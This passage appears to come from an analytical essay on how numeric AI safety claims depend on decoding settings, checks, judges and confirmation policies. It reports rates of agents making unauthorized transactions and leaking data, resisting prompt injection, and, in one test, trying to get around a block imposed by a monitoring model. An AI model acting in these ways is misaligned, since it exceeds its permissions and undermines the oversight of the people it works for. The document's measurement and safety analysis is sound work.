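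| | Greedy decoding | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owed refunds withheld by the agent | 0 | 0.2 | 10.8 | 71.5 |
| Refunds issued by the agent but not owed | 20 | 17.7 | 21.5 | 57.8 |
| All errors without checks | 20 | 17.9 | 32.2 | 129.3 |
| All errors with the payment check only | 1.0 | 1.1 | 11.9 | 74.4 |
| All errors with both checks | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 6.5 |

If the shop currently runs the agent at T = 1 without checks, switching to greedy decoding reduces the errors from 32.2 to 20. All 20 are payments to the manipulative customers, who now succeed every time. Keeping T = 1 and adding both checks reduces the errors to 1.6. The hazards are the same in every cell of the table, and only the expected number of times the system reaches them changes.

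Temperature still matters, since about four times as many errors get past both checks at T = 2 as at T = 1. The analyst might therefore add a constraint that the temperature must not exceed 1, or that the decoder must choose the refund token greedily while sampling the rest of the reply. These constraints would be in addition to those on the prompt, the database and the people who can change the settings.

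The check's 95% catch rate needs as much scrutiny as the temperature. If the agent makes a mistake because an order record is out of date, a check that reads the same record will approve the mistake. The check would catch nearly all of the decoder's sampling errors but none of these. This is the kind of common cause Leveson warns about, and a shop that tested the check only on sampling errors would overestimate its protection.

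Hydari and Iqbal also recommend validating an agent's actions before they take effect, especially actions that involve money, customers or records. Zhao argues that the accuracy of a model's responses can't establish the reliability of a workflow that also includes retrieval, tools and human review, so any numerical target for the model has to follow from a target for the whole system.

### The same weights with a different instruction

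Configuration also matters a great deal in real models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes a test in which agents work with email, web browsers, sales software and other workplace tools. OpenAI made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task could be completed safely. It ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tells the agent when to stop and ask the user for approval, such as before a purchase. Users get the policy by default.

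| Model | Unauthorized transactions, no policy | Unauthorized transactions, with policy | All misaligned outcomes, no policy | All misaligned outcomes, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Replacing Sol with Astra, without the policy, reduced the rate to 6.8%. Changing the instructions was about as effective here as changing the weights, which suggests that risk depends substantially on both.

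The size of Astra's advantage also depends on the configuration. Without the policy, Sol made unauthorized transactions 5.6 times as often as Astra, but only 1.7 times as often with it. Luna and Sol change places on the overall measure, although the differences between them are small enough that chance might explain the swap. The policy didn't reduce Astra's rate of data exfiltration, the leaking of information to outsiders, which was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it.

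A confirmation policy is weaker than the shop's payment check because the policy works only if the model follows it, while the payment check works regardless of what the model does.

### What a numeric safety claim has to state

"This model fails 1% of the time" is not yet a claim that anyone can test. For the shop's agent, a usable version would need something like the following:

| What to state | Example |
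|---|---|
| Weights | An open model, identified by the exact version of its file |
| Decoding settings | T = 1, no top-k or top-p, a new seed for each run |
| Serving mode | Ordinary batching in vLLM, 16-bit numbers |
| Rest of the configuration | Versions of the prompt, the tools and both checks |
| Request profile | Conversations drawn at random from last month's English-language customers |
| Failure and unit | An owed refund withheld or an unowed one paid, counted per conversation |
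| Number of tries | One run per conversation |
| Judge | A named model with a fixed set of instructions, audited by staff |
| Result | The measured rate and its 95% upper bound |

Zhao adds a review date and a separate version number for the judge, because changing the judge can change the measured rate even if the service stays the same.

The judge can dominate the result when failures are rare. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.5%, and the judge catches 80% of the failures but also flags 1% of the good answers. The measured rate will be

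$$0.005 \times 0.8 + 0.995 \times 0.01 \approx 1.4\%$$

That is nearly three times the true rate, and most of the flagged answers are false alarms. A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct the measured rate by subtracting the false-alarm rate and dividing the result by the difference between 80% and 1%. To learn the error rates, the tester needs people to audit a sample of the judge's decisions, including some answers it passed.

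A claim about failure rates has to distinguish the share of answers that fail from the share of requests that fail at least once, because the second can rise with the number of tries. OpenAI reports both kinds of figure for prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, counted per query. On a different set of attacks from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, the estimated chance that at least one attack would succeed in 15 attempts was 8.5%.

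A company should compare its limit with the upper bound, not just the measured rate. In Zhao's billing example, the limit is 2.5%, and he supposes a measured rate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%. This evidence doesn't support accepting the service, but it doesn't show that the true rate is above the limit either. Twelve failures in 667 independent conversations would produce roughly these figures. If the measured rate stayed at 1.8%, the company would need about 1,500 conversations to bring the upper bound below 2.5%.

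Even a claim that states all of this covers only reliability under ordinary use. Zhao warns that a low average failure probability doesn't by itself establish safety or security. Safety also depends on how bad the failures are, and security is a separate question because attackers choose their requests in response to the defences.

### Why a greedy test can't support a claim about sampling

If 3,000 randomly drawn requests produce no failures under greedy decoding, the 3/n bound supports a claim that fewer than one in 1,000 requests fail under greedy decoding, but not the same claim about the agent at T = 1.

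A safe answer under greedy decoding reveals little about how often sampling would fail. Suppose an agent chooses among three actions with probabilities of 34%, 33% and 33% at T = 1, and only the most likely one is safe. If every request were like this, a greedy test would record no failures, but sampling at T = 1 would fail 66% of the time. Real models are unlikely to be that bad, though a tester needs sampled runs to check this. Larsen found that full compliance with harmful requests was less common at T = 1 than at lower temperatures.

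A sampled test can't support a claim about greedy deployment either. The four-step agent fails 10% of the time at T = 1 and always fails under greedy decoding. Hydari and Iqbal recommend deterministic runs for diagnosis but caution that such runs don't show how an agent will behave in production.

### What developers reported in 2026

OpenAI's report on Astra gives several of these items, though not for every test. One test recorded whether the agent tried to get around a block just after a second model had blocked one of its commands. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra never did. OpenAI says it ran the test without its system-level safeguards and created it after Astra's training had ended.

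The description of that test gives neither the temperature nor the number of runs. The missing temperature matters less than it would for an open model because developers can't change it on Astra, though readers still have to assume that OpenAI tests the model at the temperature it serves. The missing number of runs matters more, because zero failures in 100 independent runs would only show with 95% confidence that Astra's failure rate is below about 3%, while zero in 3,000 would lower that bound to about 0.1%. OpenAI does give 95% confidence intervals for another set of tests, which use prompts designed to defeat the model's refusals.

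OpenAI built many of its tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, and it says that the error rates don't represent average production traffic. A simulation based on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks comes closer to ordinary use. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misaligned behaviour than Sol on the same tasks. But these employees are not typical customers, and OpenAI presents the result mainly as evidence about internal use.

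These figures are therefore better for comparing models than for checking whether a model meets a numeric limit, though even comparisons need care. OpenAI notes that its results for older models may come from later versions than those it first launched, and that changes to the tests and graders make scores from earlier reports hard to compare. It also corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the test.

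OpenAI says it tests without safeguards to make sure that "the model's underlying behavior" is acceptable. This sounds like the underlying hazard in premise 5. Such testing is sensible because a safeguard may fail, but the model still needs a prompt, an effort level and a decoding rule to produce any behaviour, so the test still applies to a particular configuration.

Anthropic's reports also show the effect of configuration. In its report on Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic says that applying its safeguards closes a gap between models in practice. In a correction in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, at "high" effort, not the maximum. A tester therefore can't assume that the highest setting brings out the most a model can do. Some of Anthropic's conclusions are qualitative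 and can't be compared directly with a limit of one failure in 1,000. For example, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes Fable 5 as posing "very low alignment risk".

Developers' safety frameworks, which set out when they will restrict or protect a model, mostly rely on capability thresholds. As Mylius describes them, the frameworks define these thresholds and the protections a model needs once it crosses one. OpenAI placed Astra above its Critical threshold for cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them. This classification concerns what the model can do in at least one favourable configuration, so it resembles the worst rate over permitted settings more than the rate in any particular product. A single greedy run could easily miss such a capability.

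The frameworks also don't fully specify who controls the configuration. Carlucci and colleagues combined public documents from several developers into a description of a typical company. They found named controls on access, commands and sandboxing, but no named person or team who writes the rules those controls enforce. They also found someone with authority to expand a deployment, but nobody with matching authority to reduce it. Companies may have assigned these roles without saying so publicly, but an outsider judging whether a published failure rate still applies would need to know who can change the settings it depends on.
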